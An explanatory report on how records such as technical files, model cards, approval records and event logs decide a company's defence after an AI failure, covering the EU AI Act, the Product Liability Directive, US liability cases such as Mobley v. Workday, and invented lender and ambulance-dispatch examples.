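# Documentation and audit trails for AI decisions: the evidence a company needs to defend an AI system after a public failure

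## What is asked of a company after its AI system fails in public

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) produce records such as test reports, published descriptions of their models, managers' sign-offs and software logs. Few people outside the engineering and compliance teams read them until a system causes harm or a scandal. Regulators, courts and reporters then ask what happened, and the company's answer depends largely on the records it kept. Companies keep some of these records voluntarily and others because laws require them, chiefly the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI.

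A hypothetical lender has built a credit-scoring model that it uses on its own loan applications and licenses to a few small banks. In March the model rejects a loan applicant aged 62. In November a newspaper reports that the model rejects people over 60 more often than younger people with similar finances. The lender has updated the model twice since March. The model has no input for age, and nobody at the company meant to penalise older people. When the story runs, nobody outside the company can tell whether the newspaper's figures are right, and perhaps nobody inside can either.

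### Who demands the records, and with what powers

If the lender operates in the EU, the first official letter may well come from its financial supervisor. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, makes that authority responsible for checking the AI systems that regulated financial institutions use in their services. Its basic powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on product checks. The supervisor can require documents and data in any format, wherever the company stores them. It can inspect without notice, enter business premises and use what it finds as evidence. The AI Act adds full access to the developer's documentation and to the data sets used to develop the model. To get the source code, the authority must show that it needs the code and that checks based on the documents and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient.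 In practice, the authority therefore mainly inspects the paperwork. Before ordering a measure, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, which is little time to reconstruct eight months of a model's history.

Much of this does not apply yet. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the Act, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case. A lender that gets into trouble before then may have to hand over its existing records, but the Act does not yet require it to keep many.

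US agencies mostly rely on general consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that can precede a lawsuit, to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic after a run of safety incidents. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials are relevant because the FTC polices deceptive practices and can compare what a company promised with what its tests had shown. The AI Act allows a similar comparison, because its definition of a system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 3*) covers sales materials as well as technical documentation.

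One American case is similar to the invented one. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest Operations had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms a protected group more than others. One input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the office said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The office also alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate. Earnest settled for $2.5 million and denies the allegations, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) noted, so the case is weak evidence of what the models did but better evidence of what a regulator wants to see. The settlement requires Earnest to maintain written policies, risk assessments, testing, inventories and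 documentation for its models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Once the refused applicant sues the lender, the applicant's lawyers can use disclosure, called discovery in American courts, to compel the lender to hand over evidence. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, shows some of the limits. Workday sells hiring software, and the plaintiffs allege that its AI screening is more likely to turn down applicants who are African American, disabled or over 40. Their lawyers asked for Workday's bias-testing data, its customers' applicant data and the demographic reports that Workday files as an employer. In an order of 29 May 2026, described in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood), the court held that attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests and that Workday had no legal right to obtain its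 customers' data on demand. It did order Workday to produce the demographic reports. Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants, so the reports are indirect evidence of what it knew about disparities.

Business customers' rights come mostly from their contracts, but their own regulators may push them to ask for evidence. US bank regulators, who revised their guidance on models in April 2026, expect banks to validate and monitor the models they buy and to document any customisation, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The small banks in the example would feel less of this pressure, since the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also have reason to ask because lawsuits against a developer can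 spread to its customers. In July 2025 the court in the Workday case ordered the company to list the employers that had used its AI screening, as The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* reported.

Shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large US companies are, can ask to inspect its books and records. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025), an amendment of March 2025 limited that right to formal records, such as board minutes and committee papers, and excluded informal email. Shareholders may still get other records if the board papers have gaps or serious inconsistencies, according to Mondaq's *Delaware's New DGCL Section 220 Amendments*. A board that never minuted a discussion of the scoring model therefore gives shareholders an argument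 for seeing more records. Shareholders can also sue over what the company told the market about its AI.

Journalists cannot compel disclosure, so they rely on leaks, court files, published documents and whatever applicants are willing to share. Curi's account of the FTC demands relied on one unnamed person, and an agency spokesperson then confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The lender can expect to learn of some accusations from reporters, with only hours to reply. The regulator and the lawyers can then check that reply too.

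### The three questions

These demands differ a great deal in legal form, but nearly all of them come down to three questions:

1. Was the system properly tested before release?
2. What did it do in this case?
3. What did the company know, and who decided?

The allegation that Earnest never checked for disparate impact is about testing, and the complaint about its refusal notices is about individual cases. The Workday court ordered the demographic reports because they are relevant to what Workday knew.

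Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The lender may have tested its model thoroughly and still have refused the 62-year-old because of a data error. Or the applicant's finances may have justified the refusal even though the model treats older people worse overall. The lender needs a log of the individual decision to explain it, and data on thousands of decisions to check for a pattern.

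The most money tends to depend on what the company knew. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that product liability depends on what was "foreseeable" and what the company "knew", and that punitive damages depend on whether it knew of a danger and released the product anyway. This is a columnists' simplification of the law, and who has to prove knowledge varies by type of claim. VandeHei and Allen add that companies that only use AI also face liability. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises such companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable.

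### Provider, deployer and the records they keep

Who should hold a record depends on the company's role. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank, employer or hospital. The AI Act also treats a company as a provider when it builds a system for its own use, so the invented lender is both the provider of the scoring model and a deployer that uses it for its own loans. The small banks are only deployers. Normally, the provider will hold the test results, and the deployer that received a particular application will hold its details.

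| Record | What it is | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | The technical documentation that a provider of a high-risk system must draw up before release under Article 11 and Annex IV of the AI Act | Testing, and part of what the provider knew |
| Model card | A short published document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits | Testing, in outline |
| System card | A longer published report, usually by an AI laboratory, on the tests and safeguards of a released system | Testing, and the risks the laboratory knew of at release |
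| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Testing, and why the company thought the results good enough |
| Approval record | A dated record of who authorised a release, change or exception, on what evidence and under what conditions | What the company knew and who decided |
| Event log | A record that a system makes automatically of what it received, did and produced while running | What happened in this case |
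| Explanation | A statement of the main reasons for an individual decision, often for the person it affects | What happened in this case, if it matches the log |

An audit trail is a linked, time-ordered set of event logs and approval records that lets an investigator reconstruct a decision. The investigator needs both kinds of record to connect an individual case to the people who put that version of the system into use.

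### Records made at the time and accounts written afterwards

Suppose that in November the lender's head of risk writes a memo saying that the team compared refusal rates by age in February, found a small gap and judged it acceptable. The original February test report, with the figures, the date and the name of the manager who accepted them, would be much stronger evidence, even if it agreed with the memo on every point. The report was written before anyone could know which answer would help the company, while the memo's author knows what happened afterwards. People also remember routine meetings poorly after nine months, and the analyst who ran the test may have left.

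In May 2025 the lending platform Upstart launched a new credit model, Model 22, praised its accuracy and raised its revenue forecast. In November it missed the forecast. It told investors that the model had "overreacted" to economic signals and that the company had "knowingly" calibrated it to be more conservative on credit, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026). The share price fell by about 10%. In April 2026 a shareholder sued, alleging that the company's earlier statements had hidden the problem. The November explanation cannot establish what executives knew in May or August. A dated record of the calibration decision or monitoring results from the summer could, and they might support either side.

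Some facts were never in anyone's memory. Nobody at the lender will recall the exact score cut-off on the day in March when the model refused the applicant. Rerunning the application in November does not help, because two updates have since changed the model. A rerun would be good evidence if the lender had saved the March version, its settings and the applicant's data at the time of the decision.

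A record with an early date can still be false. The February report could contain a mistake, or a manager could have written it with a future lawsuit in mind. It could also harm the company, since a report that found an age gap and led to no action is strong proof that the company knew about the gap. Accounts written afterwards are also useful, because somebody has to explain how the records fit together, and they are persuasive when each step cites a document that already existed.

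### Why companies often cannot reconstruct events

Many companies could not produce such documents. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) shows how this happens through a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions about mortgages. The bank licenses a large language model (an AI model that generates text) and trains it further on old customer-service transcripts, after a risk committee has approved both the model and the data. Engineers write prompt templates (standing instructions that frame each customer's question), set how long and how varied the answers are, connect the model to current rates and eligibility rules, and add filters. They then use a switch called a feature flag to release the assistant to some customers, and keep updating it.

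Months later, a customer complains because the assistant steered them to a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable for their income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was answering in that channel at the time, which prompts and settings it used, and how the feature flag was set. It also has to know who approved that release and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, software release logs, configuration files and email threads.

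Ojewale and colleagues don't count how many companies are in this position, so "many" is their judgment, though a plausible one given what each tool is for. Experiment trackers record data sets, code versions and scores so that developers can repeat a training run, but they often omit who approved a change and on what conditions. Managers give approvals by email, so the approvals stay there. A model card describes the model at release and does not follow later changes. Each of these records can be accurate without being linked to the others. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording both technical events and approvals in a single tamper-evident ledger, which would reveal any later alteration. They concede that the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice, but it would no longer depend on memory for the versions, settings and approvals.

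A credit-scoring model has fewer components to track than a chatbot. It has no prompts, but its versions, cut-offs, data feeds and manual overrides can each change independently. Gathering the records is harder when they belong to different companies. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs had also subpoenaed third parties for applicant data. Some replied that the plaintiffs should get it from Workday, but the court then found that Workday did not control its customers' data. Someone refused by one of the small banks could be sent back and forth in the same way, because the bank would hold the application and the lender would hold the model.

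## Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can produce the record that would settle a case. The party that bears it must persuade the court of a fact, and loses on that point if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In most civil cases, that party is the claimant. American courts generally require the fact to be more likely than not, while many European courts require a higher degree of probability.

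This can reward a company for keeping poor records, because a claimant who has never seen inside the system has little other evidence. Lawmakers can respond by requiring the company to hand over evidence. They can also create a rebuttable presumption, a fact that a court treats as proved unless the other side disproves it. The EU has done both for defective products.

### Which claims the EU directive covers

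The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software is a product under it, and an AI provider is a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

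The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, discrimination and pure economic loss should not trigger liability by themselves. The 62-year-old loan applicant therefore has no claim under the directive and would have to rely on discrimination law or some other rule.

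A second invented company sells AI software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and an ambulance service uses it. One night the software rates a man's chest pain as low priority, the ambulance comes 40 minutes late, and he suffers permanent heart damage. The software is not a medical device.

### Disclosure once the claim is plausible

Under Article 9, the man can get evidence from the company before he has proved his case. He first has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, perhaps his medical records and the times of the call and the ambulance's arrival. The company must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. The company can also ask for evidence, such as the man's medical history, if it shows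 that it needs the material for its defence.

A court can also order a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form. According to the preamble, this may include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the material it has. The ambulance software company might have to turn raw log files into a readable account of one call, which is much easier if it already keeps an audit trail. This is a big change in countries where litigants have traditionally had little access to each other's files. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

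If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the software was defective. It is less clear what happens if the company never made a log, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. A court might find that there was nothing to disclose, but the company would still have no record of the call to help it rebut the other presumptions.

### The presumptions and the records that could rebut them

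Under Article 10, the claimant must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In five situations, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, but the company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

| Trigger | What the court presumes | Records that could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Test reports and event logs showing that the software was safe, if the court still accepts them |
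| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The technical file and test reports, if they show that the product met the rule or was safe regardless |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | An event log showing normal operation, or use that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |
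| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The event log, read with the deployer's records, showing another cause |
| Proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Test results for similar cases, the safety case and the event log |

The last row matters most for AI. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Its example of a complex causal link is a claim that would require someone to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The man would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but he would not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the model works. He would then need to show only that a defect was likely. Since this presumption can apply even after full disclosure, the company cannot avoid it by handing over a large volume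 of documents that nobody can interpret.

To rebut it, the company would want a log of the software's input, its ranking and the version running that night. It would also want tests on similar calls, including ones in which callers describe a heart attack in unusual words. An average accuracy of 97% would help less, because the model might still have failed on most calls of this kind.

The ambulance service's records could show that a human dispatcher had the right information and delayed the ambulance for an unrelated reason. That helps the company if it means the software did not cause the harm. If the dispatcher's mistake and a software defect both contributed, Article 13 prevents the company from using the mistake to reduce what it owes the man.

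A published warning is an even weaker defence, because the preamble rules out avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". Disclosing poor results on unusual calls in a model card will not make an unsafe product safe, and it might help the claimant show that the problem was foreseeable. Version records also matter because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Claimants could argue that all copies of one software version form such a series, so a company that loses one case would want to show exactly which customers had that version.

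### The defences a manufacturer must prove

Even if the software was defective, the company can escape liability by proving one of several defences under Article 11. A few of these will rarely matter for AI. One applies when the company never placed the product on the market, as with a stolen prototype. An approval record showing that nobody had authorised its release would help. Another applies when a legal requirement caused the defect. The company would need a design record that identifies the requirement and shows why it left no safer choice.

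A software company usually cannot defend itself, as the maker of an ordinary product might, by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control, whether or not it supplies them, and nearly every company that sells AI as an online service can. The company selling the ambulance software therefore could not avoid liability by proving that its original model was sound and that an October update introduced the fault.

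The company has more defences available when the customer changes the product. If the ambulance service retrained the model without the company's consent, the contract, the record of the delivered version and the service's own change log could show that responsibility had shifted to the service. If the company had authorised the retraining, the same records could weaken its defence. Delivery logs could also show that the company had supplied a safety update that the service never installed.

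The supplier of a component, such as a general-purpose language model inside the ambulance software, has a separate defence if it can show that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The main evidence would be the specifications and messages exchanged during integration.

To use the state-of-knowledge defence, the company must prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a sincere memo saying that the team did not know about the defect would not help. The relevant period continues for as long as the company controls the product, so the company would need to follow its pre-release literature review with dated records of new research, incident reports and repeat tests. If, six months before the call, a researcher had published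 a way to detect the failure, the defence would probably fail, even if nobody at the company had read the paper.

EU countries can restrict this defence. Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude it and Hungary limits it for medicines, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier wording for the "excessive difficulties" test. The directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that test, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

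### What starts on 9 December 2026

The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", which left out that day, so a correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive, which has none of these presumptions. But according to the preamble, an old AI system becomes a new product when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, so the company needs a record of when each major version went live and how it changed the risk.

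EU countries must also put the directive into national law, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

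Sweden is likely to miss the deadline, since the bill a parliamentary committee backed in November would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Claimants generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. Where a country is late, courts have to interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, and some claimants will have only the old rules or a claim against the state.

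The directive also takes effect almost a year before the AI Act's postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. This gap mainly delays claimants' use of the presumption based on breaking a mandatory safety rule. The preamble applies that presumption to products that lack logging functions required by law. Ranking emergency calls is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but a missing log does not breach the Act's logging duty until that duty applies. For medical devices and machinery, other safety laws already impose requirements, so a claimant can use the presumption without waiting for the AI Act's duties.

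The other four presumptions do not depend on the AI Act. From 9 December the company can face a presumption if it withheld evidence, the software obviously malfunctioned, the harm was typical of the defect, or the technology was too complex for the claimant. The company may have no legal duty to keep logs yet, but without them it will struggle to rebut any of these presumptions. If it waits until December 2027 to start logging, it could spend a year exposed to claims it lacks the evidence to answer.

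The gap is larger for discrimination and financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

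### Negligence, design defects and punitive damages in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and most injury claims depend on state law. In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. Test reports and approval records are therefore much more useful than under the EU directive, where having taken care is no defence. They can show what risks the company looked for, what it found and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

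A design defect claim concerns the product itself. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state supreme court, a claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. For AI, the best evidence would be a comparison, made before release, of the company's design with other models, thresholds or safeguards. American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

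Punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate the victim, usually require more than carelessness. In California the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a conscious disregard of people's safety. To punish a company for an employee's conduct, the claimant must also link that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent, for example by showing that this person authorised it. An approval record can therefore be the most damaging document in the case if it shows that an executive saw a serious test failure and released the model without any safeguards. The company would have been better off making a different decision than keeping no record, since a missing record might only raise questions about why it is missing.

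### Discrimination claims and *Mobley v. Workday*

US employment law divides the burden of proof in a disparate-impact case. The applicant must first identify a hiring practice and show that it disproportionately harms a protected group. Under Title VII, the federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, the employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful and less discriminatory alternative. In age cases the employer faces an easier standard, but must still prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

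A validation study can be the core of that defence. It tests whether a selection method measures something that matters for the job, for instance by comparing candidates' scores with their later performance. A bias test, by contrast, measures whether groups get different results. An employer whose selection method produces a disparity could still win with a good validation study, but the study could fail if it covered warehouse workers and the claimant applied for an office job. The lender in the first example could make a similar argument by showing that low scores predicted missed payments equally well for older and younger borrowers, though credit law has its own tests.

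The Workday case has not reached that stage, but it shows how hard it can be for applicants to meet their own burden of proof. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, saying that companies using Workday's tools had rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claim to proceed, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

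At first the applicants needed relatively little evidence. Mobley asked to notify other applicants over 40, and four of the applicants supported his request by declaring that they had applied for hundreds of jobs and received automated rejections for posts they were qualified for (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025 order). Judge Lin granted the request. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, but dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because it did not describe how the tools discriminated (HR Dive, 2026). The plaintiffs then alleged that the software picked up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. In June she let that claim and the California state-law claims proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

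The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring the other claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of these people "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday also says that the evidence handed over in the case contains no age data and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

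Event logs tied to individual applications could establish whether the AI scored a particular applicant. If neither Workday nor its customers kept these logs, their absence may hurt applicants, who have to prove that they belong in the group. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. Comparing rejection rates among all applicants would provide much better evidence.

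Workday's argument that each customer configures the tools separately makes a class action harder, but it could hurt Workday later because it also makes it harder for one validation study to cover every customer. Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but it may not be able to rely on tests that it has kept privileged.

Federal agencies are less likely to help applicants than they were when the case began. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had backed Mobley in court but had never brought an AI case of its own, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*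 (2026). Applicants can still sue, and some states are strengthening their protections. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). An employer there could presumably still defend its selection criteria, but could not simply blame the software.

### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

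Texas gives companies an unusually direct reason to follow a recognised framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, including unlawful discrimination. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and a company is presumed to have used reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise.

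After a complaint, the attorney general can demand:

- the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits
- the type of data used to train it
- the categories of data it takes as input
- its outputs
- the metrics used to evaluate it
- its known limitations
- the monitoring and user safeguards after release
- other relevant documents that the attorney general reasonably needs.

Most of the named items are high-level descriptions, and a good model card would cover about half of them. It would normally leave out monitoring after release. It would also contain little about intent, so the catch-all at the end could matter most in a serious case.

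A company can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through feedback, testing or state agency guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework. The company needs records showing that the review took place and found the violation, because a framework certificate alone is not a complete defence. It also has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and must document the fix.

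Colorado's 2024 AI act went further. It required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which starts in January 2027, focuses on notices, explanations and records for automated decisions. It drops both the general duty of reasonable care and the framework defence, so compliance programmes that still cite a Colorado safe harbour for following NIST are out of date.

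### What following a framework proves

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. NIST does not issue certificates for it or decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, contains requirements for an organisation's AI management system, such as assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An independent body can certify that the organisation meets them.

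In a negligence case, either can be useful evidence of reasonable care, particularly if the company adopted it well before the incident and can show the resulting work, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, a US appeals court held the owners responsible for not having working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them. A whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and AI companies could be too, even if they all follow the same framework.

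A certificate also covers a management system within a defined scope. It does not establish that a given model was accurate, that the tests included the right people or that the version in use had passed them. It would help the company even less under the EU directive, because a careful process does not excuse a defective product. There, it could only lead the court to better evidence, such as the tests the process produced.

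Suppose the lender obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January and its procedures required a monthly comparison of refusal rates by age. A full set of reports from February to October is strong evidence of care if somebody acted on them. If the reports stop in April, the applicant's lawyer can use the procedures to show that the lender knew what to check and stopped checking.

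## The technical file required by the EU AI Act

A technical file covers one AI system, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages its AI work in general. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to keep the file up to date after release. The file has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements and be clear enough for the authorities to check.

*Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the minimum contents in nine points but gives little guidance on how much to write under each. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), provides more detail in a guide that grew out of a pilot programme with companies. The guide isn't binding and predates the 2026 amendments to the Act, but it helps show what an inspector might look for.

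### The nine points of Annex IV

**Point 1** is a general description of the system. It covers the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier versions, the hardware and software involved, and the instructions for deployers. The intended purpose matters most in a dispute because it largely determines which uses the provider had to test. If the lender's file limits the model to personal loans and one of the small banks uses it for mortgages, the lender can partly answer a refused mortgage applicant, unless it advertised broader uses in its sales brochures.

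**Point 2**, the longest, covers design and development. The provider must describe how it built the system, including any pre-trained model from another company and any changes it made to that model. It must also give its key design choices, the reasons for them and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. It must explain what the system optimises for, because a lending model that minimises missed payments will refuse different people from one that maximises profit.

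Unintended discrimination can easily start with an undocumented assumption. For example, a long unbroken salary may be a reasonable sign of reliability for a 40-year-old applicant, but a pensioner has no salary.

The provider must record any trade-off it made in meeting the Act's requirements, for example between accuracy and robustness. AESIA expects the entry to identify the requirements in conflict, the reason for the compromise, how it works and its consequences. In AESIA's example, the provider of a system for awarding public aid accepts slightly more false positives so that the system wrongly refuses fewer families. A real file would need to give both error rates before and after the change, so that a reviewer can check the size of the trade-off.

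Point 2 requires the provider to document where its training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned that data. AESIA wants the reason for deleting any outliers and a sample of the deleted records. This evidence could be decisive for the lender. If a cleaning step had removed everyone without a salary as an anomaly, most pensioners would be missing from the training data, and nobody could tell why from the final data set.

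Point 2 also covers the system's architecture, the computing resources used, human oversight, planned changes and cybersecurity. Its most valuable requirement in a dispute is "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". AESIA expects each record to include the date, the versions of the data and the system, the results and the signature. The word "all" means a provider that ran five tests cannot file only the best report. The signature shows who took responsibility for the test, but not necessarily who approved the release.

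**Point 3** covers the system's limits. The provider must give the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for the specific groups on whom the system will be used. It must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk (including discrimination), human oversight and the input data the system needs. AESIA's example of an unintended outcome is an aid system that refuses an eligible family because the family's details are incomplete or unlike anything in the training data.

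The list of unintended outcomes can help either side. If the lender listed unfair refusals of pensioners, it foresaw the problem and must show how it responded. If the lender left them out, the applicant's lawyer can ask whether a competent credit modeller would have thought of them.

To measure accuracy by group, a provider needs to know who belongs to each group. The lender has its applicants' dates of birth, but it may have no data on ethnicity or disability. Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed providers to use such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. Once the data is deleted, the signed test report may be the best remaining evidence of what the test found.

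**Point 4** requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. For example, if 95% of borrowers repay their loans, a model that approves everybody is 95% accurate but identifies none of the borrowers who will default. **Point 5** requires a detailed description of the risk management system.

**Point 6** covers relevant changes during the system's life. AESIA wants each entry to give the date, the version, the reason for the change, test results from before and after, and the parts of the file the provider revised. The lender has updated its model twice since March, so it needs these entries to show which description and test results applied when the model refused the 62-year-old.

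**Point 7** lists the harmonised standards that the provider applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements. **Point 8** is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, a signed statement in which the provider takes sole responsibility for the system's compliance. **Point 9** describes how the provider will evaluate the system's performance after release and includes its monitoring plan.

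### Three entries from the lender's file

The figures below are invented. Both columns could describe the same model.

| Point | Weak entry | Entry that would survive questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Design choice and trade-off (point 2) | The model uses income stability because it predicts repayment. The team struck an appropriate balance between accuracy and fairness. | The model uses months of unbroken income. Version A counted only salaries, and version B also counts pensions. On the same past loans, A would have refused 15% of the over-60s who repaid, and B 11%. B missed three more defaults per 1,000 loans. The credit committee chose B on 11 February and accepted the extra losses. |
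| Accuracy for particular groups (point 3) | The model is 92% accurate and performs consistently across customer groups. | Among past borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 9% of those aged 60 or under and 11% of those over 60. The second figure is based on 1,900 people. Neither figure covers people whom the lender had refused in the past, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. |
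| Changes over the lifecycle (point 6) | June: new data supplier and minor improvements. | Version 3.1, live on 9 June, uses bank data from a new supplier. In a test on 2 June, refusals of over-60s who had repaid rose from 11% to 16%, because the supplier labels some pensions as transfers. The team corrected the labels, and a second test on 5 June gave 11%. Both signed reports are attached. Points 2 and 3 have new data descriptions. |

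The weak entries may well be true, but a supervisor could not check them without questioning the lender's staff. An outsider could recalculate the figures in the stronger entries from the saved data. An investigator could also use the June entry to find a likely cause if the gap had widened again by November.

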